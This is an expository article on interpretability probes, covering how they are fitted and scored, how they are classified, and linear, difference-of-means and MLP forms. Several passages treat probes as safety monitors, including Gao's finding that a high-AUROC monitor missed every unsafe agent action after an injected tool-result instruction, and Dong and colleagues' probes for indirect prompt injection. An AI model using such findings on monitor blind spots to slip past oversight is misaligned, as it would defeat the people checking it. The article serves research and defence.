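# Interpretability probes: their families, and how they are evaluated by category

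## What a probe is and what its score means

An interpretability probe is a small model, or sometimes a fixed rule, that predicts a property from the internal numbers of a neural network. The property may be grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun, or related to safety, such as whether a statement is a lie or a request belongs to a cyberattack. Engineers specify how a network learns but not what its internal numbers mean, and a probe is one of the less compute-intensive ways to find out something about them. Researchers first built probes to study what networks learn about language and images, and Google DeepMind now also uses them as alarms on its Gemini models. Much of the argument about probes is over how much one can conclude from a high score.

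### Layers, tokens and activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer adds two updates to every token's vector. The first, from attention, brings in information from other tokens. The second comes from a small network called an MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes this as a running sum, in which the vector at a given layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. By the middle layers, the vector for "bank" can therefore contain information about the word "river" from earlier in the sentence.

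An activation is the vector a network computes at one layer for one token, or for a whole input if the experimenter averages over its tokens. A 40-layer model processing 500 tokens produces 20,000 such vectors, so anyone building a probe must first choose which to use.

Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives names to the parts. The probed model is a function $f$ that maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat{y}$. Its makers trained it on some original dataset $\mathcal{D}_O$ for a purpose of their own, such as predicting the next word. Its representation of $x$ at layer $l$ is $f_l(x)$, the activation. The probe is a second function, $g$, which maps $f_l(x)$ to a guess $\hat{z}$ about a property $z$. The researcher fits $g$ on a probing dataset $\mathcal{D}_P$, a collection of inputs labelled with $z$, and $f$ stays frozen throughout. Belinkov writes the resulting score as

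$$\mathrm{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P).$$

A probe's score depends on the model, the data used to train the model, the probe, and the labelled data. Changing any of these can change the score, though people often attribute it to the model alone, as when they say that a model "scores 97 on part of speech".

The freezing matters too. If the fitting could alter $f$, the researcher would be teaching the network the property instead of measuring whether it was there. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system: they take readings and leave the system alone. Their own probe has a very simple form,

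$$g(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are the only numbers that the fitting adjusts, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities that sum to one. Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, meaning that the fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

### One experiment from start to finish

Part-of-speech tagging is a good example because its labels are uncontroversial and the procedure takes only a few steps. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, a 2018 language model trained on 5.5 billion words without part-of-speech tags. They took their labels from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which every word has one of 45 tags, such as singular noun, plural noun or base form of a verb.

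Hewitt and Liang ran the sentences through ELMo and kept each word's activation from the first recurrent layer. They used the standard division of the Treebank into training, development and test portions, with 39,832 sentences for training. Their probe had the same linear form as Alain and Bengio's. Its matrix has 45 rows, one for each tag. Each row produces a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, and the probe predicts the tag with the highest sum. Fitting adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which raises the probability of correct tags. Hewitt and Liang halved the step size whenever a pass over the data failed to lower the error on the development portion to a new minimum, and they stopped after four such passes in a row.

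The probe then correctly tagged 97.2% of the words in the development portion. This figure is slightly inflated because the same portion was also used to decide when to stop fitting. A more cautious design holds out another portion for the final test, but with a probe this simple the difference is probably small.

Whether 97.2% is a high score depends on what it is compared with. Belinkov makes this point with an invented score of 87.8 and lists the comparisons that researchers have used. The low baselines are the accuracy of always answering with the most common label, the score of a probe on simpler word vectors that ignore context, and the score of a probe on a copy of the network with random weights. The high ones are human performance and the score of a model trained from scratch only to predict $z$. Scores on random-weight networks can be surprisingly high. When Alain and Bengio put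 probes on a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in the later layers, so 98% accuracy on that task would not by itself show that a network had learned anything.

A probe's score also depends on which property it tests. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review that includes 147 probing studies, fits a regression to 1,577 reported accuracy scores and finds that part of speech and other properties of single words are associated with higher scores, while argument structure (which verbs take which objects) is associated with lower ones. So a score of 97.2% on part-of-speech tags is weak evidence about how well ELMo handles the rest of English syntax.

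Researchers usually fit a probe at every layer and compare the scores. Alain and Bengio did this for ResNet-50, an image classifier with a thousand possible answers. A probe on the raw image got 99% of validation pictures wrong. The error then fell at almost every block of layers and reached 31% at the last one. The later layers cannot have gained information about the picture, because none enters the network after the input. In general, if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $Z$ cannot carry more information about $X$ than $Y$ does. Alain and Bengio explain the falling error by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file in hexadecimal digits. The printout holds more information, but a person in the savannah could only use the photograph in time. Similarly, a linear probe's score measures how far the network has put a property into a form that a weighted sum can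 pick out, not how much information is there.

### Accuracy, F1, AUROC and error rates

Accuracy is one of several metrics in use, and they can give different results for the same predictions. Suppose a simpler probe decides only whether a word is a verb, and it gives the ten words of "The dogs bark when trains pass and guests leave early" the invented scores below. It answers "verb" whenever the score exceeds a threshold of 0.5.

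| Word | Really a verb? | Probe's score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| bark | yes | 0.90 | verb |
| trains | no | 0.70 | verb (wrong) |
| pass | yes | 0.60 | verb |
| dogs | no | 0.40 | not a verb |
| guests | no | 0.20 | not a verb |
| leave | yes | 0.18 | not a verb (wrong) |
| early | no | 0.12 | not a verb |
| when | no | 0.10 | not a verb |
| and | no | 0.05 | not a verb |
| The | no | 0.02 | not a verb |

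Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, here 8 out of 10. When one class is much larger than the other, accuracy makes a probe look better than it is. In this example, a useless probe that always predicts "not a verb" would still get 7 out of 10.

Macro F1 is a stricter measure that gives every class equal weight, whatever its size. For each class, precision is the share of the probe's answers for that class that are right, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the probe finds. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, and macro F1 is the average of F1 over the classes. For verbs, precision and recall are both 2/3, so F1 is 0.67. For the other words, both are 6/7, so F1 is 0.86, and macro F1 is 0.76. The useless probe gets 0 on verbs and 0.82 on the other words, so its macro F1 is 0.41.

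The false positive rate is the share of negative examples that the probe flags, which is 1 in 7 here because it flags "trains". The false negative rate is the share of positive examples that it misses, which is 1 in 3 because it misses "leave". Both rates depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.15, the probe would catch all three verbs, but it would also flag "dogs" and "guests", raising the false positive rate to 3 in 7.

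AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does away with the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-).$$

Pairing each of the three verbs with each of the seven other words gives 21 pairs. The probe ranks 17 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 17/21, or about 0.81. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

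AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, which makes it useful for comparing probes but also means it can mislead anyone who wants to use one as an alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, built monitors for a language-model agent that had just received a tool result with a malicious instruction hidden in it. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 for predicting whether the agent would carry out the instruction. Gao then set its threshold on separate data to allow false alarms in at most 5% of cases. At that threshold, the monitor caught none of the 38 test cases in which the agent had done something unsafe. Gao treats the result as under-supported because the plan had called for 40 positive cases. Even so, it shows that a monitor can have a high AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, and still miss unsafe actions at the strict thresholds an alarm has to use.

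A false positive rate also needs a unit, such as a step or a task. If a monitor checks ten steps of a harmless task, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each, the chance of at least one false alarm during the task is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. An operator who pays for a human to review every flagged task will care about the per-task rate.

### How the method spread

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, trace the idea of probing to neuroscience studies from 2003, 2005 and 2008, in which researchers trained models to relate patterns of brain activity to what people were seeing or to the nouns they were shown. In 2015 Arne Köhn, and separately Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers on word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016 others probed sentence embeddings and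 the hidden states of translation systems, and Alain and Bengio applied the idea to image networks under the name "probes". Studies of linguistic properties have continued. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) still uses linear and shallow non-linear classifiers to study word identity and inflection at every layer of 25 modern language models.

The newer use of probes is monitoring. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes Google DeepMind has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The simplest version takes a weighted sum of the activation at each token, averages over the tokens, and triggers a safeguard if the result passes a threshold. Checking every request with a second language model could double the cost of serving it, whereas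 a probe uses activations that the first model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes cost less than 1/10,000 as much to run as a prompted language model, with comparable or better error rates on their tests.

### From a score to a claim about the model

Papers on probing often move in one step from a good score to the statement that a model "represents", "encodes" or "knows" something. Spelled out, the inference has four premises:

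1. The probe beats a fair baseline on held-out data.
2. The score comes from the representation and not from the probe's own learning.
3. The labels track the intended property $z$ and not a correlate of it.
4. The model uses the information when it produces its output.

Therefore the model represents $z$.

The second premise is in doubt whenever the probe is powerful. Ivanova and colleagues explain that neuroscientists call the extreme case "decoding from the retina". A strong enough decoder could identify objects from activity in the retina, but nobody thinks that the retina recognises objects, so the decoder must be doing the recognising. One check for this problem is a control task, which gives the same inputs random labels that a probe can only memorise.

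The third premise can fail even for a very simple probe. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency. It correlates with part of speech, so a probe might predict part-of-speech tags well by picking up how common a word is. Testing on held-out data doesn't rule this out, because the correlation usually holds there too.

The fourth premise can fail because a network may carry information, left over from earlier processing, that nothing downstream uses. A probe cannot distinguish this from information the model does use, because the researcher fits the probe after the fact and never consults the model's output. Distinguishing them requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activation and observes what the model then does. Some writers would drop this premise and call anything decodable "represented". Part of the disagreement is verbal, since Belinkov found that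 researchers use words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" for what a probe measures, often without defining them. But Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in their definition of a feature, and a reader told that a model represents deception will normally assume the deception affects what the model does.

Many useful conclusions don't require all four premises. The first alone supports the claim that someone can predict the labels from the activations. That is enough for a privacy audit, because if an outsider can recover a patient's sex from stored activations, information has leaked, whether or not the model uses it and however complex the probe must be. Premises 1 to 3 together support the claim that the property is accessible at that layer to a probe of that kind. Belinkov considers relative versions of this claim, such as that one representation yields the property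 more easily than another, much safer than absolute claims about how good a representation is.

A low score does not establish that the property is missing from the network, although early papers read it that way. The probe may equally be too weak for the form in which the network holds the property. Barez and colleagues count the conclusion "not encoded" among the improper uses of probing.

A monitor requires premises 1 and 3 but not premise 4, since an alarm that goes off at the right times is useful whether or not the model relies on the signal behind it. It also matters little if the probe does some of the computation itself, as long as it still works on new data. Premise 3 matters more here than in a linguistic study. Requests for help with a cyberattack closely resemble ordinary requests from people who defend computer systems, and a probe that had only learned to recognise discussion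 of software vulnerabilities would flag both.

Premise 1 also becomes harder to satisfy, since the fair baseline for a monitor is a good classifier that reads the text. Gao points out that an activation is a fixed function of the model's input, so in principle it contains no information that the full input lacks. A probe can still win in practice, because real classifiers have limited data and computing power. Gao therefore separates three claims: that a probe can rank held-out examples, that it adds something to a strong competitor with access to the same visible information, and that it works as an alarm at a threshold fixed in advance. Of the four test settings, two supported the second claim and two supported only the first. None supported the third, although the activation-based monitors in all four had AUROCs of roughly 0.87 or more.

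## How probes are sorted into families

Researchers have not agreed on a taxonomy of probes. They have grouped probes by the part of the network they read, whether they need labels, their mathematical form and their purpose. A probe family is a group of probes that share a form, a fitting method or a kind of output, and a probe can belong to more than one family.

### What researchers have called probing

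Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field before building *Holmes*, a benchmark of what language models know about language. They searched about 28,000 papers, mostly from language-processing conferences between 2015 and August 2023, for the words "probe" and "probing", and found 493 candidates. After removing irrelevant papers and adding well-known studies that used other terms, such as "diagnostic classifier", they had 274 papers.

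Waldis and colleagues sorted the papers into four groups by method. Classifier-based probing, which fits a linear or shallow model to activations, accounted for 74%. Mask-based probing, in which the language model fills a gap in a sentence, accounted for another 20%. Attention-based probing examines attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. The fourth group contains all other methods. They report about 3% for "attention patterns or other approaches", but this may refer to attention alone, since the three percentages add up to 97.

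Mask-based probing tests a model's output, so it doesn't fit the definition of a probe as something that reads activations. For example, a researcher might give a model "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table" and check whether it prefers "are" to "is". About a fifth of the papers in the count use this method and therefore don't study probes as defined here. The difference matters because, as Waldis and colleagues argue, tests based on a model's answers also measure other skills, such as following instructions. Their own benchmark therefore uses only classifiers on activations.

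The boundaries between the other groups are also unclear. Waldis and colleagues classify a 2020 study by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, on choosing which dimensions of an activation to read, as "other". Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2022), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, classify the same study as probing, because it fits a classifier and uses it to find important neurons. Only 12.5% of the 274 papers were mainly about probing methods, which may be one reason why the terminology never settled. The count is a poor guide to current practice in monitoring, since it stops in 2023 and covers studies of language.

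### Groupings made for other purposes

Kramár and colleagues, whose probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, compare three categories, which they say they separate for clarity: probe architectures from earlier work, new probe architectures, and classifiers based on large language models. This division suits a paper that has to show whether its new designs beat the old ones and a prompted Gemini model. It wouldn't work as a general taxonomy, partly because architectures that are new now will later count as earlier work. The third category also includes methods that aren't probes, since a prompted language model reads the user's text rather than a model's activations. It includes a hybrid as well, in which a probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model.

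In the same paper, Kramár and colleagues more usefully divide each probe into two steps. The first transforms every token's activation, and the second aggregates the results into one score for the whole input. The simple linear probe leaves the activations unchanged in the first step and averages in the second. An MLP probe transforms the activations with a small neural network. Their MultiMax probe changes the aggregation step by picking out the highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging. This division lets a researcher change one step while keeping the other fixed, to see which affects the score.

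Surveys of interpretability cover much more than probes, and their groupings depend on each survey's purpose. Barez and colleagues want to know which methods can support claims about safety, so they sort them by strength of evidence. Behavioural tests show what a model does, while mechanistic methods can show how it does so by intervening on its internals. Probes fall between the two in strength of evidence. The survey's summary table lists them as an example of "concept-based" methods, but the text also gives them their own heading.

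In *Toward Transparent AI*, written with engineers in mind, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) sort interpretability methods by the part of the network they explain (weights, neurons, subnetworks or internal representations) and by whether researchers apply them during or after training. They place probing under internal representations, after training, which distinguishes it from other methods but does little to distinguish one probe from another. Attention and concept vectors have separate headings, although a linear probe also produces a concept vector, meaning a direction in activation space that stands for a concept. Räuker and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy sometimes divides related methods.

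In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) ask which units of a network make good building blocks for causal explanations. They sort studies by the type of unit, such as a layer, neuron, attention head or direction, and by how researchers search for the relevant ones. Their account also explains why most probes need fitting. A researcher can test the 4,096 neurons in a 4,096-number activation one by one, but the activation has infinitely many directions, so finding a useful one requires optimisation, either with labels, as in most probing, or without.

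Another survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025), divides methods into reading, which finds concepts such as honesty inside a model, and control, which changes them.

### Five lines of classification

Sajjad and colleagues compared five classes of methods on seven attributes, including their inputs and outputs, whether they need labels, and whether they connect to the model's predictions. Most differences between probes fall under five attributes: the probe's input, how researchers fit it, its form, its output, and whether they use it only to observe the model or also to intervene on it.

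The smallest thing a probe can read is a neuron, which is one number in an activation. Researchers often find relevant neurons by fitting a linear probe to the whole activation and ranking the neurons by the size of their weights. Sajjad and colleagues explain that the ranking depends on the penalty used to fit the probe. An L1 penalty (on the absolute size of the weights) pushes most weights to zero and picks out a few specialised neurons, while an L2 penalty (on their squares) favours groups of neurons that carry the property together. Other probes read the activations of every token in a sequence. Attention patterns consist of weights between tokens, not activations. Despite their name, the "attention probes" that Kramár and colleagues describe read activations rather than the model's attention patterns, and they use their own learned weights to weight the tokens by importance.

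Most probes are fitted on labelled examples. Others use contrast pairs, which are inputs that differ mainly in the property of interest, such as an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question. A few need no fitting of their own. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) compares trained linear probes with ones constructed from an analysis of how a network combines items with their positions. One task is to read the second number of a sequence such as "2 1 7 5 10 5" from the network's final activation.

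The words "supervised" and "unsupervised" are not much help in drawing this distinction, because papers use them inconsistently. Bartoszcze and colleagues call contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that separates true from false statements, unsupervised in one section and supervised in another. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses "unsupervised" for probes trained on synthetic data and "supervised" for probes trained on BLiMP, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Stating where the training signal came from is clearer.

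The third line, form, separates linear probes from non-linear ones, but structural probes, which recover the grammatical tree of a sentence, appear on both sides. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) counts them as linear, along with their spectral, polar and orthogonal variants, and lists non-linear probes separately. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) says that they need a quadratic geometry. Each description fits one step of the probe, which first multiplies activations by a matrix (linear) and then measures squared distances between words (quadratic). Distance probes such as these are therefore best treated as a separate form.

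*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* also proposes a test for deciding which forms are principled. Two networks can do the same computation while storing it in different coordinates, so that an activation $h$ in one corresponds to $h' = Ah + c$ in the other, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. A family of probes meant to reveal structure in the network shouldn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Linear probes pass, because

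$$Wh' + b = W(Ah + c) + b = (WA)h + (Wc + b),$$

which is another linear probe on $h$. Probes restricted to a single neuron fail, since a change of coordinates can spread one neuron's value over many. A single-neuron probe can still be informative, but only if there is some reason to think that the network's own coordinates are special.

The fourth way to sort probes is by their output. Most probes output a class, such as "noun", or a score that a threshold turns into a class. Others output a number. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* fits a regression probe that predicts the log-probability the model gives to the sentence so far, adjusted for length. Structural probes produce trees, and some newer methods produce text. The type of output limits how researchers can score a probe. Accuracy and AUROC work for classes, but someone has to decide what counts as a partly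 correct tree or an acceptable sentence.

The last distinction is between observing and intervening, and it classifies experiments more than probes. A probe by definition leaves activations unchanged, but some methods with "probing" in their names change them. In amnesic probing, for example, researchers remove the information a probe has found and observe how the model's behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues say that an ordinary probe can become part of a mechanistic analysis once researchers use its direction to intervene.

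The table places the main families on the five lines. The entries describe typical cases.

| Family | Reads | Fitted on | Form | Output | Observes or intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | one activation, or an average over tokens | labels | linear | class | observes; its direction can also steer |
| MLP classifier | one activation, or all tokens' activations | labels | nonlinear | class | observes |
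| Sequence probe | all tokens' activations | labels | linear or nonlinear, plus an aggregation | one score per input | observes |
| Regression probe | one activation | numerical targets | usually linear | number | observes |
| Neuron probe | one or a few neurons | labels | linear or Gaussian | class, or a ranking of neurons | observes |
| Structural probe | the activations of all words in a sentence | labelled trees | distance | tree | observes |
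| Contrast-pair probe | one activation | contrast pairs, with or without labels | usually linear | score | observes; its direction can also steer |
| Attention-based method | attention patterns | labels or nothing | fixed rule or classifier | relation between words | observes |
| Lens | one activation | nothing, or the model's own outputs | linear map, then softmax | probabilities of tokens | observes |
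| Probe on SAE latents | latents computed from an activation | activations without labels, then labels | nonlinear overall | class | observes |
| Text decoder | one or more activations | questions and answers, or nothing | language model | text | observes the probed model's original run |

One probe can belong to several families. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues test is a linear classifier, and also a sequence probe because it averages over every token of the input. They call it a baseline architecture. Waldis and colleagues would call it classifier-based, and Mueller and colleagues would call it a supervised search for a direction. Fitting it on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests would also make it a contrast-pair probe.

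Comparisons between families are hard to interpret because the families overlap. Suppose a contrast-pair probe beats a linear classifier at detecting lies. Both probes may be linear and differ only in their training data, in which case the data explains the result, not the form of the probe. If the linear classifier also read a different layer, that could explain the result too. A comparison is much easier to interpret when the probes differ in only one way.

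### Four border cases

The logit lens applies the model's output matrix, which normally turns the final activation into scores for the next token, to activations from earlier layers. It meets the definition of a probe because it is a fixed rule that turns an activation into a prediction without changing the activation. Barez and colleagues discuss it alongside probing classifiers rather than as one of them, since nobody fits a classifier or chooses a property to look for. The tuned lens adds a fitted adjustment at each layer, with the model's final output as its target. Bartoszcze and colleagues list it under "other types of probes". It would be odd to exclude it for taking its target from the model, since the regression probe for log-probabilities does the same and is plainly a probe.

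A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active units out of many, called latents. A researcher can then fit a linear classifier $g$ to the latents. Because the SAE's encoder $E$ is fixed by then, the combination $g(E(h))$ is a function of the activation $h$ and counts as a probe. It is nonlinear in $h$ because the encoder contains a nonlinear step. Labels are used only after the SAE is trained, whether the researcher fits a classifier or just picks the latent that best tracks the labels. Mueller and colleagues note that SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly, so a low score may mean that the encoder lost the property.

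A difference-of-means direction is the average activation on examples with a property minus the average on examples without it. In an invented two-dimensional example, the average is (3, 1) for honest answers and (1, 2) for dishonest ones, so the direction is (2, −1). To read a new activation (2, 2), a researcher multiplies it by the direction entry by entry and adds the results, which gives 4 − 2 = 2 and leaves the activation unchanged. To steer the model, the researcher adds the direction to the activation, which becomes (4, 1), and the later layers compute with the new values. Only the first use is probing. Bartoszcze and colleagues would put the two uses under reading and control, which seems right because a direction that is useful for detecting honesty may still be poor for steering it.

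The hardest case to classify is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, as in LatentQA. Like a linear probe, it takes an activation as input, learns from examples with known answers and leaves the probed model frozen. A prompted Gemini classifier is further from a probe because it reads text. The main objection to calling LatentQA a probe is that probes are supposed to be small, and a language model brings a great deal of knowledge of its own. It may work out the original input from the activation and then answer from that. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found this failure to be severe and common. LatentQA also lets a user ask about something new each time, whereas an ordinary probe detects a property chosen when it is fitted. It makes sense to treat text decoders like this as a separate family at the edge of probing, and to treat a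 correct answer from one as weaker evidence about the activation than the same answer from a linear probe.

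## Probes trained on labelled activations

Some probes fitted on labelled examples read a single vector per input, and others read the vectors of all its tokens.

When a probe reads a single vector, the researcher has to choose which token to take it from, and this choice can make a large difference. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether the tool result an agent had just received contained an indirect prompt injection. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or other tool result that an agent will read. On Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, probes that read a token near the start of the agent's turn reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98 at the best layer. The best probe that read the token just after the finished tool call reached only 0.79.

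### Logistic regression

The most common probe is logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the activation $h$ and turns it into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the two-class case of Alain and Bengio's softmax probe. Fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2,$$

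where $y_i$ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, and $\lambda$ is the strength of an L2 penalty. Leaving the penalty aside, each step of the fitting moves $w$ in proportion to $(y-p)h$ for every example. If the probe gives a lie a probability of 0.1, the step adds 0.9$h$ to $w$, multiplied by the step size. If the probability is already 0.99, the step adds almost nothing. So the examples that the probe gets wrong or barely right have the most influence on its final direction.

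The penalty matters because an activation often contains more numbers than there are training examples. With 4,096 numbers and 1,000 examples, some $w$ will almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Without a penalty, the fitting can then keep lowering the error by making $w$ longer. As it does, the direction of $w$ approaches that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. A few unusual examples can determine where that boundary lies.

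Published recipes differ mainly in how they choose the penalty. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) rescales each number in the activation to mean zero and variance one, then uses a fixed penalty strength of 10, taken from earlier work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried ten penalty settings for each dataset and kept the one with the best AUROC on validation data. If the training activations are rescaled, new activations must be rescaled with the same means and variances, because the probe's weights were fitted to that scale.

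Logistic regression sometimes needs little data. Dong and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.909 with 256 training examples, on a test set whose attacks, tasks and system prompts were absent from training.

### Difference of means

A simpler probe needs no optimisation at all. It uses the difference-of-means direction, the average positive activation minus the average negative one:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

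The score of a new activation $h$ is $\theta^\top h$. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) introduced this method as "mass-mean probing" in a study of true and false statements. Other papers call it difference-in-means.

AUROC can be computed from the scores alone, but a yes-or-no answer also requires a threshold. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) sets the threshold halfway between the average scores of the two classes. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) keeps $\theta$ fixed and fits only the bias $b$ by logistic regression, which also gives probabilities.

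The method works particularly well with contrast pairs. The difference between the two averages is then the average of the differences within pairs, so anything that adds the same amount to both activations in a pair, such as a shared topic, cancels out. With unpaired data, a difference in topic between the two classes becomes part of $\theta$.

### Correcting for covariance

The difference of means ignores how the examples vary within each class. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Negative examples average (0, 0) and positive examples average (1, 0). Within each class, the two numbers follow a normal distribution with variance 1 each and correlation 0.8.

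The difference-of-means direction is (1, 0), so this probe reads the first number and ignores the second. To find its AUROC, divide the distance between the average scores by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. The result, $d'$, converts to an AUROC through the standard normal distribution function $\Phi$:

$$d' = \frac{w^\top(\mu^+-\mu^-)}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}, \qquad \mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

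where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within a class. For the direction (1, 0), the distance and the standard deviation are both 1, so $d' = 1$ and the AUROC is about 0.76.

The covariance-corrected direction is $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, which statisticians know as Fisher's linear discriminant. Here

$$\Sigma^{-1}\theta = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.8\\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

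Along this direction the average scores are still 1 apart, but the variance falls to $1 + 0.64 - 2(0.8)(0.8) = 0.36$. The standard deviation is therefore 0.6, $d'$ is about 1.67, and the AUROC rises to about 0.88.

The second number helps, even though its average is the same in both classes, because it carries information about the noise in the first. For instance, the first number alone ranks a negative example at (1.2, 1.5) above a positive one at (0.4, −0.6). But the negative example's second number is also high, which suggests that random variation pushed both numbers up. Subtracting 0.8 times the second number from the first gives the negative example a score of 0 and the positive one 0.88, which ranks them correctly.

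Real activations have thousands of numbers, so the covariance matrix is hard to estimate. For an activation of 2,304 numbers it has about 2.7 million distinct entries, and with fewer examples than numbers it has no inverse at all. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* reduces the problem by keeping only the 200 directions of greatest variance before applying the correction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, add a constant to the diagonal instead:

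$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-).$$

A very large $\lambda$ gives the plain difference of means, and a smaller one applies more of the correction. In the two-number example, setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the direction (1, −0.4) and an AUROC of about 0.84. The full correction does better, but only because the example assumes the covariance is known exactly.

Sadeghi and Becker tested 13 values of $\lambda$ on three open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and Yelp reviews labelled as positive or negative. The plain difference of means had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89. The best corrected directions reached 0.96 to 0.98, with $\lambda$ between one and three times the average within-class variance. The gain is larger than in the worked example, but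 it was measured on held-out parts of the same datasets, where the correction should help most.

Logistic regression also adjusts for covariance, without computing $\Sigma$ explicitly. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data, it finds the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$ if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. Real activations may not meet these conditions. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that the two directions were close to interchangeable on balanced tasks with well-separated classes, but that they may diverge more on harder tasks.

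### When the plain difference is still preferable

The correction relies on the covariance staying the same. Suppose the correlation between the two numbers is −0.8 in new data instead of 0.8, while the class averages don't change. The corrected direction (1, −0.8) then adds noise instead of removing it. The variance of its scores rises to 2.92 and its AUROC falls to about 0.66, while the plain direction (1, 0) still gets 0.76. For this reason, Marks and Tegmark used the corrected direction only on test data from the dataset used for fitting, and the plain direction on all other datasets.

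The plain difference is also usually the better choice for changing a model's behaviour. In the two-number example, the classes differ only in the first number, but adding the corrected direction to an activation would also lower the second. A direction that filters out noise well therefore need not be the direction along which the classes differ.

Sadeghi and Becker checked this by steering each model along different directions, setting the strength so that each direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, a direction close to the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the plain difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the plain difference in the main experiment, though directions between the two steered better. The choice of texts explains part of this discrepancy between truthfulness and sentiment. When they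 used the same texts for probing and steering, the effect of the sentiment direction at $\lambda$ equal to the average variance fell to between 22% and 54% of the plain difference's effect.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* uses two directions, the corrected one to measure accuracy and the plain difference to trace which parts of the model produce the signal. Using one direction for both purposes is convenient but often has drawbacks.

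### Multilayer perceptrons

All the probes so far compute a weighted sum, which can't detect some properties. Suppose a network stores two features as 0 or 1, and the property is present when exactly one of them is 1. The positive cases are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the negative cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1). For any weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the two positive scores add up to $w_1 + w_2$, and so do the two negative scores. The positive scores therefore can't both be higher than both negative scores, so no threshold separates the classes.

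A multilayer perceptron (MLP) can solve this problem. With one hidden layer it has the form

$$g(h) = a^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Ah + c) + b,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Two hidden units are enough here, because

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - h_1) = |h_1 - h_2|,$$

which is 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise.

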